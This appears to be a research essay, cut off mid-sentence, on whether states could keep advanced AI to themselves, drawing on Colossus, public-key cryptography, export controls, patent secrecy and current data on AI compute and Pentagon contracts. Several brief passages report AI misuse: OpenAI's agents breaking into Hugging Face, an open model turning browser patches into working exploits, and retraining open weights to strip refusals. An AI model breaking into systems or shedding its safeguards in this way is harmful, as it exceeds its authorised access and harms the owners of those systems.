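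Zweibelson (2026) argues forcefully for the first premise in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press. He uses "AGI" for a system that greatly exceeds people in every relevant domain, which other writers call superintelligence. He argues that the first nation to get it may immediately gain a military advantage that no nuclear or conventional arsenal could deter, and that its rivals would have no other way to regain parity. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has called for a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI.

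The article opens by imagining that OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and the US government uses emergency powers to seize it in 2027. This illustrates premise 2, but in the same story China announces its own AGI in 2027 after stealing and reverse-engineering American work, which contradicts premises 3 and 4. Zweibelson also expects general AI within about a decade, so he supports the prediction's claim about governments but rejects its claim about what computers can do.

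*Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a thesis by an army major at the US Army's staff college, likewise argues that superintelligence would give an asymmetric advantage to whoever could develop and control it. But Hopkins lists five earlier military revolutions, from the creation of the modern state to nuclear weapons, and observes that the first adopters gained prominence "if only temporarily", until others had to follow. If that pattern holds, a state could gain a great deal from being first without keeping the technology to itself for long.

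### Colossus

Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, fits the prediction better than any other known case. It was a specialised machine, a government agency used it for war, and the public had never heard of it.

From 1941 the German High Command relied increasingly on a teleprinter cipher machine that British codebreakers nicknamed Tunny. Copeland explains in *Colossus* that Tunny disguised each letter of a message by adding another letter to it, and that a set of rotating wheels generated the letters to add. To read a message, the codebreakers had to work out the wheels' starting position.

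William Tutte, a mathematician at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, found a way to recognise the right position. It exploited one regularity in the movement of the wheels, which held about 70 per cent of the time, and another in the German text, which held about 60 per cent of the time. If the codebreakers processed the intercepted message in a certain way and compared it with the output of the correct wheel position, the two agreed whenever both regularities held or both failed. Treating the regularities as independent, this happens with a probability of

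0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

A wrong position gives agreement only about half the time. In a message of 5,000 letters, the correct position would produce about 200 more agreements than that, while chance typically shifts the count by about 35. The difference was easy to see once somebody had counted the agreements for every position. But the two wheels involved had 41 and 31 positions, which makes 1,271 combinations, and counting the agreements for each one by hand would have taken far too long to do for every message.

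Thomas Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, proposed to do the counting with between one and two thousand electronic valves. Most engineers thought so many valves would keep failing, and the authorities at Bletchley Park doubted him too. Flowers knew from his work on telephone exchanges that valves were reliable if left switched on, and he began building the machine, Colossus, on his own initiative. It read 5,000 characters a second, so it could test all 1,271 combinations on a 5,000-letter message in about 21 minutes. The codebreakers first used Colossus on a message on 5 February 1944, and it immediately doubled their output. Ten were running when Germany surrendered.

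After the war, Churchill ordered the destruction of the Colossus machines, and the Official Secrets Act barred everyone who had worked on them from discussing them. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept two and appears to have run the last one until 1960. The British government released photographs of the machines in 1975. The computer scientist Brian Randell then got permission to present a paper at a 1976 conference, but officials asked him not to imply that Colossus was built for codebreaking, according to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*. Three of the codebreakers, Good, Michie and Timms, had written a full account at the end of the war, *The general report on Tunny* (1945), which Britain released in June 2000.

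Colossus therefore strongly supports premise 3, at least as far as the public is concerned. Secrecy from other governments was weaker. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, sent deciphered Tunny messages to Moscow during the war, so Stalin's government knew that Britain could read them. The British public didn't find out until more than thirty years later.

Britain kept Colossus secret for much longer than it kept its technical lead. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army had commissioned to calculate the paths of artillery shells, began work at the end of 1945, about two years after Colossus first ran, and became public soon afterwards. Staff also took their knowledge with them when they left Bletchley Park. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University and received racks of electronics from the dismantled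 machines. By June 1948, little more than four years after Colossus first ran, his laboratory had built and run a general-purpose computer. It was the first electronic computer to store its program in memory, so it could change jobs by loading another program, whereas the specialised Colossus needed new switch and plug settings for each job.

On premise 5, Copeland believes that destroying the machines seriously harmed science and British industry, since engineers could quickly have adapted them for civilian research. Nobody can know how British computing would have developed otherwise. GCHQ did gain some further benefit from secrecy. It used the surviving machines to check random keys for British diplomatic messages, and Copeland suggests it may also have read the traffic of foreign users of captured Tunny machines, who would not have known the cipher was unsafe.

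### Public-key encryption

GCHQ's next great secret was a piece of mathematics. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key, and the British military struggled to distribute keys safely. *Non-secret encryption* reports that in 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ proposed that the receiver could instead publish an operation that anyone could use to scramble a message but only the receiver could reverse. Ellis could not find a suitable operation, but Clifford Cocks, a young recruit to the agency, found one in November 1973.

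Cocks's method was essentially what is now called RSA. For example, the receiver might choose two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publish their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver then raises 31 to a secret power, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. To find the secret 7, an eavesdropper would have to know that 33 is 3 × 11. Anyone can factor 33, but no one has published a practical way for a conventional computer to factor the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

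Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, discovered a related method in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published much the same method in the United States in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in 1977. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. It describes their ideas as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet.

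GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when it put online the first of six papers that its staff had written between 1970 and 1987, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports. In *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, a message to a mailing list on 16 December, Blaze (1997) called Ellis's history the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that experts consider GCHQ's claims valid, though some suspicion is reasonable because the agency made them only after others had become famous for the discovery. GCHQ later released two of Ellis's papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

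GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but had it to itself for less than four. No one leaked or stole it. Mathematicians elsewhere were working on the same problem and solved it independently, without needing special equipment.

The method was also worth more outside government than inside. An army can send keys by courier, though this is expensive, because it knows in advance who needs them, but an online shop cannot do this for every stranger who might buy something. GCHQ had little reason in 1973 to foresee online shopping, and a state that withholds a technology may be unable to know what the civilian market for it would have been worth.

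### Export limits in the 1990s

By the 1990s anyone could look up public-key encryption in a textbook, so the United States tried to control products instead of knowledge. It classed strong encryption software as a munition, which companies could not export without a licence. They could get quick approval for software with keys of only 40 bits, so some sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

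A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, took three and a half hours to find one using about 250 of the university's computers. Browsers sold inside the United States used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

The policy did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules on software did not cover printed books, so supporters published PGP's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. Foreign companies could also write their own strong encryption software, so the policy cost American firms sales without making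 foreign messages any easier to read. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, of any key length, after a single review.

The US government also limited exports of fast computers, which are useful for designing nuclear weapons. From 1996 a civilian buyer in a country such as Russia or China needed a US licence to get a computer rated above 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials had to keep raising the limit to avoid restricting office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer by surrounding it with tanks, because it was fast enough to fall under the rules. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 limit.

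Neither policy gave the state sole possession of the technology, since Americans could buy the strongest encryption and the fastest desktop computers throughout the decade. The limits probably slowed some foreign buyers, especially buyers of the largest machines, which few firms could make. They were least effective for products that sold in the millions and for software that anyone could copy for free.

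### Invention secrecy orders

The United States can also silence private inventors under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office compare new patent applications with a list of sensitive subjects and pass possible matches to a defence agency. If the agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office imposes a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and can be fined or imprisoned for describing the invention to anyone. An order lasts a year in peacetime, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

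Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the current list of subjects is itself classified. The last readable version dates from 1971 and includes chemical weapons, but also inflatable boats and solar generators. Inventors can claim compensation, though a 1980 congressional report found that this right was mostly illusory.

The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the Patent Office, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

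| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

The sources for the 2025 row are weaker. The numbers of new and rescinded orders come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page that its publisher has evidently updated since, and the number for private inventors comes from *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript. Both give the same total, 6,543, which equals the previous year's official figure plus the new orders minus the rescinded ones (6,471 + 102 − 30).

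Patent secrecy orders last a long time. Between 2020 and 2024, agencies lifted an average of 16 a year out of roughly 6,100, or about one in 380. These figures are limited evidence of state power over private technology, because most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. About 40 per cent of the new orders in 2024 were of the type that the Patent Office labels "export control", and only 94 were of the main type for classified inventions. The orders are also rare. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) counts 1,171 new ones among 5.8 million patent applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000.

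Gross mainly studies the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25. Most of the orders ended together on 30 November 1945, which makes this a large test of premises 3 and 5. To find out whether secrecy had worked, he searched other publications for technical terms that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. The terms seldom appeared until after the war, which suggests that the policy kept the technology out of public view.

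Secrecy also had drawbacks. Firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time, apparently because a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Evidence from the chemical company Du Pont suggests that firms could not sell the inventions while they were secret. Large firms suffered less than small ones. Even some of the officials who ran the system worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work.

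By the end of 1945 fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy. Nuclear weapons are the strongest example of states keeping a technology to themselves for a long time, although the American monopoly ended in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Other states later built bombs, but no private person has one, because the materials are scarce and hard to hide, and have few civilian uses in the form a bomb requires. A technology can therefore remain unavailable to the public long after its principles are widely known.

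A secrecy order would be a poor way to seize a modern AI model. It applies only to patent applicants, and a company can keep a model's parameters as a trade secret without applying for a patent. An order also can't keep a method secret once its inventor has published it, and Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law made the system less effective by giving inventors more room to disclose an invention before they file.

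### Two state programmes for advanced AI

In the 1980s two governments tried to build advanced AI themselves. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted computers that could converse, translate and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. They chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. They also designed special machines to do many of these derivations at once. The project spent more than 50 billion yen (about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates) over ten years.

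The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion by 1993. It aimed at machine intelligence through three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. All three would draw on shared work in vision, speech, reasoning and parallel computers.

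Both programmes produced useful research but missed their main goals. The Japanese engineers built working parallel computers and advanced the study of logic programming, but there was no market for the machines, and ordinary workstations and personal computers eventually became faster. The American vehicle could follow a road slowly under favourable conditions, and it contributed to later work on self-driving cars. Strategic Computing also helped fund DART, a planning program that the US military used to schedule transport during the 1991 Gulf War. By one widely repeated estimate, DART saved enough money within four years to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI in the previous three decades.

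These results count against premise 2, because both governments had money and a strong motive but could not buy a machine that nobody yet knew how to build. Colossus had been different, since Flowers already knew how to build it and lacked only official support. Neither government tried to keep the research to itself. DARPA paid universities and companies that published much of their work, and in 1992 Japan offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

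The two failures don't show that general AI is impossible. The computers of the 1980s were extremely weak by today's standards, and both programmes depended heavily on rules that people wrote by hand. Language models now converse, translate and answer questions across many fields, which is much of what the Japanese planners wanted, but they use a different method and arrived some thirty years later than planned.

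### Which conditions favoured control

With Colossus and public-key encryption, the secret outlasted the technical lead by decades.

| Case | How long the secret lasted | How long the technical lead lasted | What ended control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 31 years for its existence, 56 for the full account | About 2 years | ENIAC became public |
| Public-key encryption | 24 to 27 years | 2 to 6 years, depending on the method | Academics found the same methods |
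| Wartime patent secrecy | Up to about 5 years for most inventions | Not measured | The government lifted most orders when the war ended |
| Encryption exports | No secret | None over foreign programmers | Free copies, foreign products and lost sales |
| Fast-computer exports | No secret | A few years at any given speed | Ordinary computers passed the limits |
| Strategic Computing | Mostly open research | No lasting lead | DARPA did not seek a monopoly |
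| Fifth Generation | Open research | No lasting lead | Japan gave the software away |

Control lasted longest when the government was the only buyer. Only intelligence services wanted a machine for breaking the German cipher Tunny, so no company had a reason to build a rival or to lobby for permission to sell one. By the 1990s, encryption software had millions of potential buyers, and the firms that wanted to supply them pressed the government to relax its rules.

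States could also keep computing to themselves more easily when few people had the necessary skill. Flowers thought he might have been the only person in Britain who realised that large numbers of valves could do reliable high-speed computing. Once electronics had spread to universities and companies, the British government could keep its own machines secret but could not prevent others from building new ones. Physical bottlenecks have a similar effect to scarce skill, because a state can monitor a uranium plant much more easily than a mathematician's work.

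Commercial AI has few of these features. It has many buyers, thousands of specialists and a large published literature. It resembles nuclear technology mainly in that training a frontier model takes scarce chips and very large data centres, which a government could monitor or seize. But copying a trained model is as easy as copying any other file, so a state that relied on controlling hardware would also have to prevent theft.

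### Secrets that nobody has revealed

Historians can study only the secrets that have come out, so the known cases probably make state control look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose intelligence agencies made ten important discoveries in 1970, five of which became public after 25 years and five of which will stay hidden for 80. A historian writing today would see only the first five and conclude that such secrets last 25 years, when the average for all ten is 52.5.

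The same bias affects estimates of technical leads. GCHQ had an incentive to disclose its work on public-key encryption only because outsiders had found it too. If an agency discovered something in 1970 that no outsider has found since, its lead already exceeds 50 years but appears in no table. Even for Colossus, much of the material in Britain's National Archives was still classified when GCHQ released new pictures of the machine in January 2024, The Record reported. In the United States, the criteria for secrecy orders remain unpublished, so the real scope of invention secrecy is unknown (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

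We cannot rule out that some government already has an AI method that nobody else knows. A method alone would be fairly easy to hide. A handful of mathematicians at GCHQ developed public-key cryptography, and the agency kept it secret for a quarter of a century. A secret frontier model would be harder to hide if it needed as much computation as the public ones do, because the government would have to obtain huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity, and specialists whose colleagues at universities and companies might notice they had left. A method that needed far less computation would remove most of those signs.

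## Observed deployment: who builds, owns and uses advanced AI

Until 2023, governments owned the most powerful publicly known AI computers. Companies have since overtaken governments by a wide margin. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, tracked the change with a dataset of about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

### Who owns the computers

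Pilz and colleagues counted a machine as an AI supercomputer if it stood on a single site, used chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine of its day. They searched the web by 12-day period and by country, used a language model to pick out names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily.

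The table lists the leading machine at five dates, with hardware costs in 2025 dollars. Colossus is unrelated to the wartime codebreaking machine of the same name.

| Date | Leading AI computer | Owner | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US Department of Energy | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese national supercomputing centre | Unknown |
| June 2023 | Frontier | US Department of Energy | $600 million |
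| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | $7 billion |

In 2019, companies held less than 40 per cent of the total performance in the dataset, and governments and universities held about 60 per cent. Summit, a powerful state-owned machine for scientific work, fitted the prediction of specialised systems held by governments. By 2025, companies held about 80 per cent and the public sector about 15, with the rest in mixed ownership. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for public ones, so the ratio between them doubled roughly every two years. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus.

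Pilz and colleagues attribute the reversal to the money companies can make. Governments usually build a few machines for research, while companies build dozens because they also have to serve millions of customers. The revenue attracts investment for the next machine.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single addition can shift the percentages noticeably. Governments tend to publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true private share may be higher. But any secret government machines would also be missing from the data.

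More recent figures show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first, for November 2026, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. All three serve companies, as do the five largest sites now under construction.

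The US government is building AI computers too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Solstice, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and be the largest AI machine in the Energy Department's laboratories. A Blackwell chip does a little over twice as many calculations a second as Nvidia's older H100, the usual unit of comparison, so Solstice would equal roughly 230,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, and that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so Solstice would add about 1.5 per cent.

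Ownership of AI computing power is private but concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that wanted control over most of the hardware would need to deal with only five companies, all American.

The organisation using a computer may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use, and governments can rent too. Oracle, for example, agreed to give the Energy Department access to AI computing while it and Nvidia helped build the government's own machines.

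### Company money and public money

Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 ran from $600 billion to $700 billion. Public research budgets are far smaller. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators urged the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI, well above actual spending at the time. The four companies' 2025 spending was nearly 13 times that target. The comparison is rough, since some of the companies' money went on ordinary cloud services and none of it was strictly a research budget. But governments can't match frontier training runs without computers of similar size. El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive public machines in the dataset, cost about $600 million each.

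Governments are also minor customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each was worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI's ran for two years. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho). If Anthropic's contract also ran for two years and paid the full amount, it would have provided about 0.2 per cent of revenue at that rate. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic little in direct sales, though the company feared wider damage to its business.

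### What the public can use

In September 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven. This is the company's own figure, and it does not account for how much each person uses the program or which version they get. It is about 900 times the 1.3 million people who had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, in its first five months. Measured by number of people, states are far from being the main users of advanced AI.

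Use can be measured by the amount of computing as well as the number of users. One intelligence analyst might use far more computing than a thousand people asking for recipes, and nobody publishes how much each group uses. Still, judging by sales figures, government demand seems to be a small part of the total.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 for anyone to download, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. By August 2025, models that fit on a home computer's graphics card matched the best performance of a year or less earlier. The newest models can still be expensive, and in 2026 developers withheld a few with strong hacking abilities from the general public. But well-equipped hobbyists have gained most abilities about a year after they appeared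 in the most advanced models.

### How long could anyone keep a lead?

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, because other people already have the files. Anyone with a copy can run the model without permission and train it further to remove refusals. Once an open-weight model has an ability, a government that wants to withhold that ability has to find and delete every copy.

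How long a capability can stay exclusive therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi, scored 159.4. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the lag of any one model is less reliable than the average.

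The gap is wider in hacking, an ability that states especially want. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer ones, a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

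A model six months behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI's researchers used one such model, GLM-5.3, to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. Anyone with suitable servers can use this ability, though a government might have wanted to keep it to itself.

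The same availability helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. The company completed the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

Model weights are even harder to withhold because companies in more than one country publish them. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. An American ban on publishing weights would not bind the Chinese companies.

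The present lag of four to seven months is better evidence about models on sale than about secret ones. Some open-weight developers learn from closed models by distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. The White House's science adviser has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 this way. If a state never let outsiders query its model, competitors would have no answers to copy and might need considerably longer to catch up. Open-weight developers could also stop publishing their models, either to sell access or because their government tells them to.

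A state would probably have to keep improving a secret model to stay ahead. If public models kept advancing at their recent pace, a secret model that nobody updated would be ordinary within a year or two, even if it never leaked.

### Commercial models on classified networks

The US military and intelligence agencies do sensitive work with frontier models supplied by companies that also serve the public. Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, the military used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

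The July 2025 contracts paid for prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) is based on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. In these documents, the four companies agreed to build tools for logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Defense Department's classified networks.

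On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on those networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). The department later added Oracle, according to *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* in the Financial Express. Some of these companies supply models, and others mainly supply the computers that run them. Reflection, a start-up that works on open models, had not yet released one.

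The list left out Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction. By September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was defending his department's side of a dispute, so his praise for the replacements deserves somewhat less weight. But the switch shows that a military could replace one general-purpose commercial model with another within months, and that it turned to competitors instead of a model of its own.

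More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil for unclassified work by May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). The platform offers versions of commercial models that their developers have adjusted for government. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

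Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said it could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect the model to other software or use it inside an email inbox. This is one anonymous person's impression, and the military was training sailors to build AI agents that same summer, so the limits may not apply to everyone. Still, it is the opposite of what the prediction implies, because the better tool was the one sold to the public.

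### How a classified version differs

Public chatbots send users' words over the internet to servers run by the developer or its cloud supplier. A classified deployment places a copy of the model inside a separate, restricted network. The Pentagon's May agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for cloud systems with information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material. TechSpot notes that the military can run the models in secure clouds that suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already provide, without building new infrastructure.

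Isolating the model protects the military's questions but makes the product less convenient. The model can't freely search the web, and a new version has to pass security checks before anyone can use it. The developer may also see less of how people use the model than with the public version, which makes it harder for the developer to enforce its own rules.

The terms of use also differ. Developers train public models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use, and one document called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told Biddle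 to disregard the confirmation. The Pentagon clearly wanted fewer restrictions, but the dispute over the document leaves it unclear which terms the companies accepted.

Lower refusal rates would change which requests a model answers, but would not make it more specialised. A version that answers questions about targeting as well as grammar has, if anything, a wider range of uses than the public one.

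The third difference is data. A classified system can give the model intelligence reports or military plans that no public chatbot could lawfully contain. The simplest method is to search a store of documents and add the relevant ones to the question, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The developer can also train the model further on such material. The public record does not show how much of this training has taken place, so a classified version might contain far more information about some subjects than the commercial version, although both started as the same general-purpose model.

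Project Maven shows military AI expanding from specialised software to general-purpose models. It began in 2017 as a drone-footage project, and by 2026 it had become a broader Palantir platform through which military users accessed Claude and later ChatGPT and Grok. General-purpose models need not replace the specialised image software, since they can summarise what it finds.

### Where the military still wants specialists

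Some automated weapons, by contrast, are specialised systems. The Phalanx gun, in US Navy service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a person pulling the trigger. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, calculates where rockets will land and ignores those heading for empty ground. Neither can do anything else. Some drones in Ukraine use image recognition on a small onboard chip to follow a target through the last stretch of their flight after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

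Armed forces have good reasons to keep such systems narrow. The systems must react in a fraction of a second, often with no connection to a data centre, and they must behave in battle as they did in tests. Large language models are slow by comparison, and their mistakes are hard to predict. Anthropic cited unreliability when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

Learning systems are also moving into jobs that used to need a pilot. In a 2020 DARPA competition, a program trained for air combat beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to nil in a simulator. In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled jet, with safety pilots on board, against a crewed one. These programs fit the prediction closely because they are specialised and military, and no civilian can buy them.

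Specialised military systems are not evidence that computing can produce only specialised AI. The public has no access to Iron Dome mainly because it is a weapon system, and the same armed forces that buy narrow programs for interceptors also buy general ones for planning and paperwork.

### Scientific use by governments

El Capitan is perhaps the best surviving example of an advanced computer that a state keeps for its own scientific and military use. Its main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. Most of that work is classified and consists of physics calculations, although its chips can also run AI.

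The Energy Department's newer effort is more closely tied to commercial AI. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission to use AI for scientific discovery, energy and national security, with Solstice as one of its main machines, according to an Argonne National Laboratory news release. The department plans to connect the AI systems to its scientific instruments and data collections. Companies can't get much of that data, so it could give the government the kind of advantage that AlphaFold got from the Protein Data Bank. If the department trained models on the data and kept them to itself, the government could control excellent specialised systems. The department could also share the models with outside researchers, as its laboratories have often done with their computers.

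### China and other states

Less is known about the Chinese government's use of AI. Pilz and colleagues found that China had about 15 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset as of March 2025, compared with 75 per cent for the United States. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid American sanctions. The figures for China are therefore less reliable than those for the United States.

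Epoch AI stresses that its "China" total covers chips sold to companies based there and does not mean government ownership. But the distinction between company and state is less clear in China, since the law obliges firms to cooperate with state intelligence work. The government could probably get any model it wanted from a domestic developer. Yet it has not so far stopped those developers from giving away many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping advanced AI for the state.

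Chinese military researchers have also used American open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. As in the United States, they started with a public general-purpose model and added specialised training. A research paper about the tool isn't proof that soldiers used it, and the most important Chinese military systems may never appear in a journal.

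Other governments use the same commercial suppliers. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and sales to these projects made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of the projects. France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have invested in domestic AI infrastructure, but most of these projects are much smaller than the leading American sites, and they depend on chips whose export the US government can block.

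### What secrecy could hide

Government use of AI is much harder to observe than ownership of large buildings. When the Pentagon announced its agreements in May 2026, it did not disclose the financial terms or describe in detail what the systems would do. Much of the paperwork that Biddle obtained is blacked out, and OpenAI was the only one of the companies whose contract for a classified deployment the government had released. Outsiders cannot tell how often a classified model influences a decision to strike, or whether an intelligence agency has trained its own.

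A secret training project is at least arithmetically possible. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second in early 2025. A hidden machine half that size, working at the 40 per cent efficiency that Pilz and colleagues assume for training, would manage 4 × 10¹⁹. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The hidden machine would need

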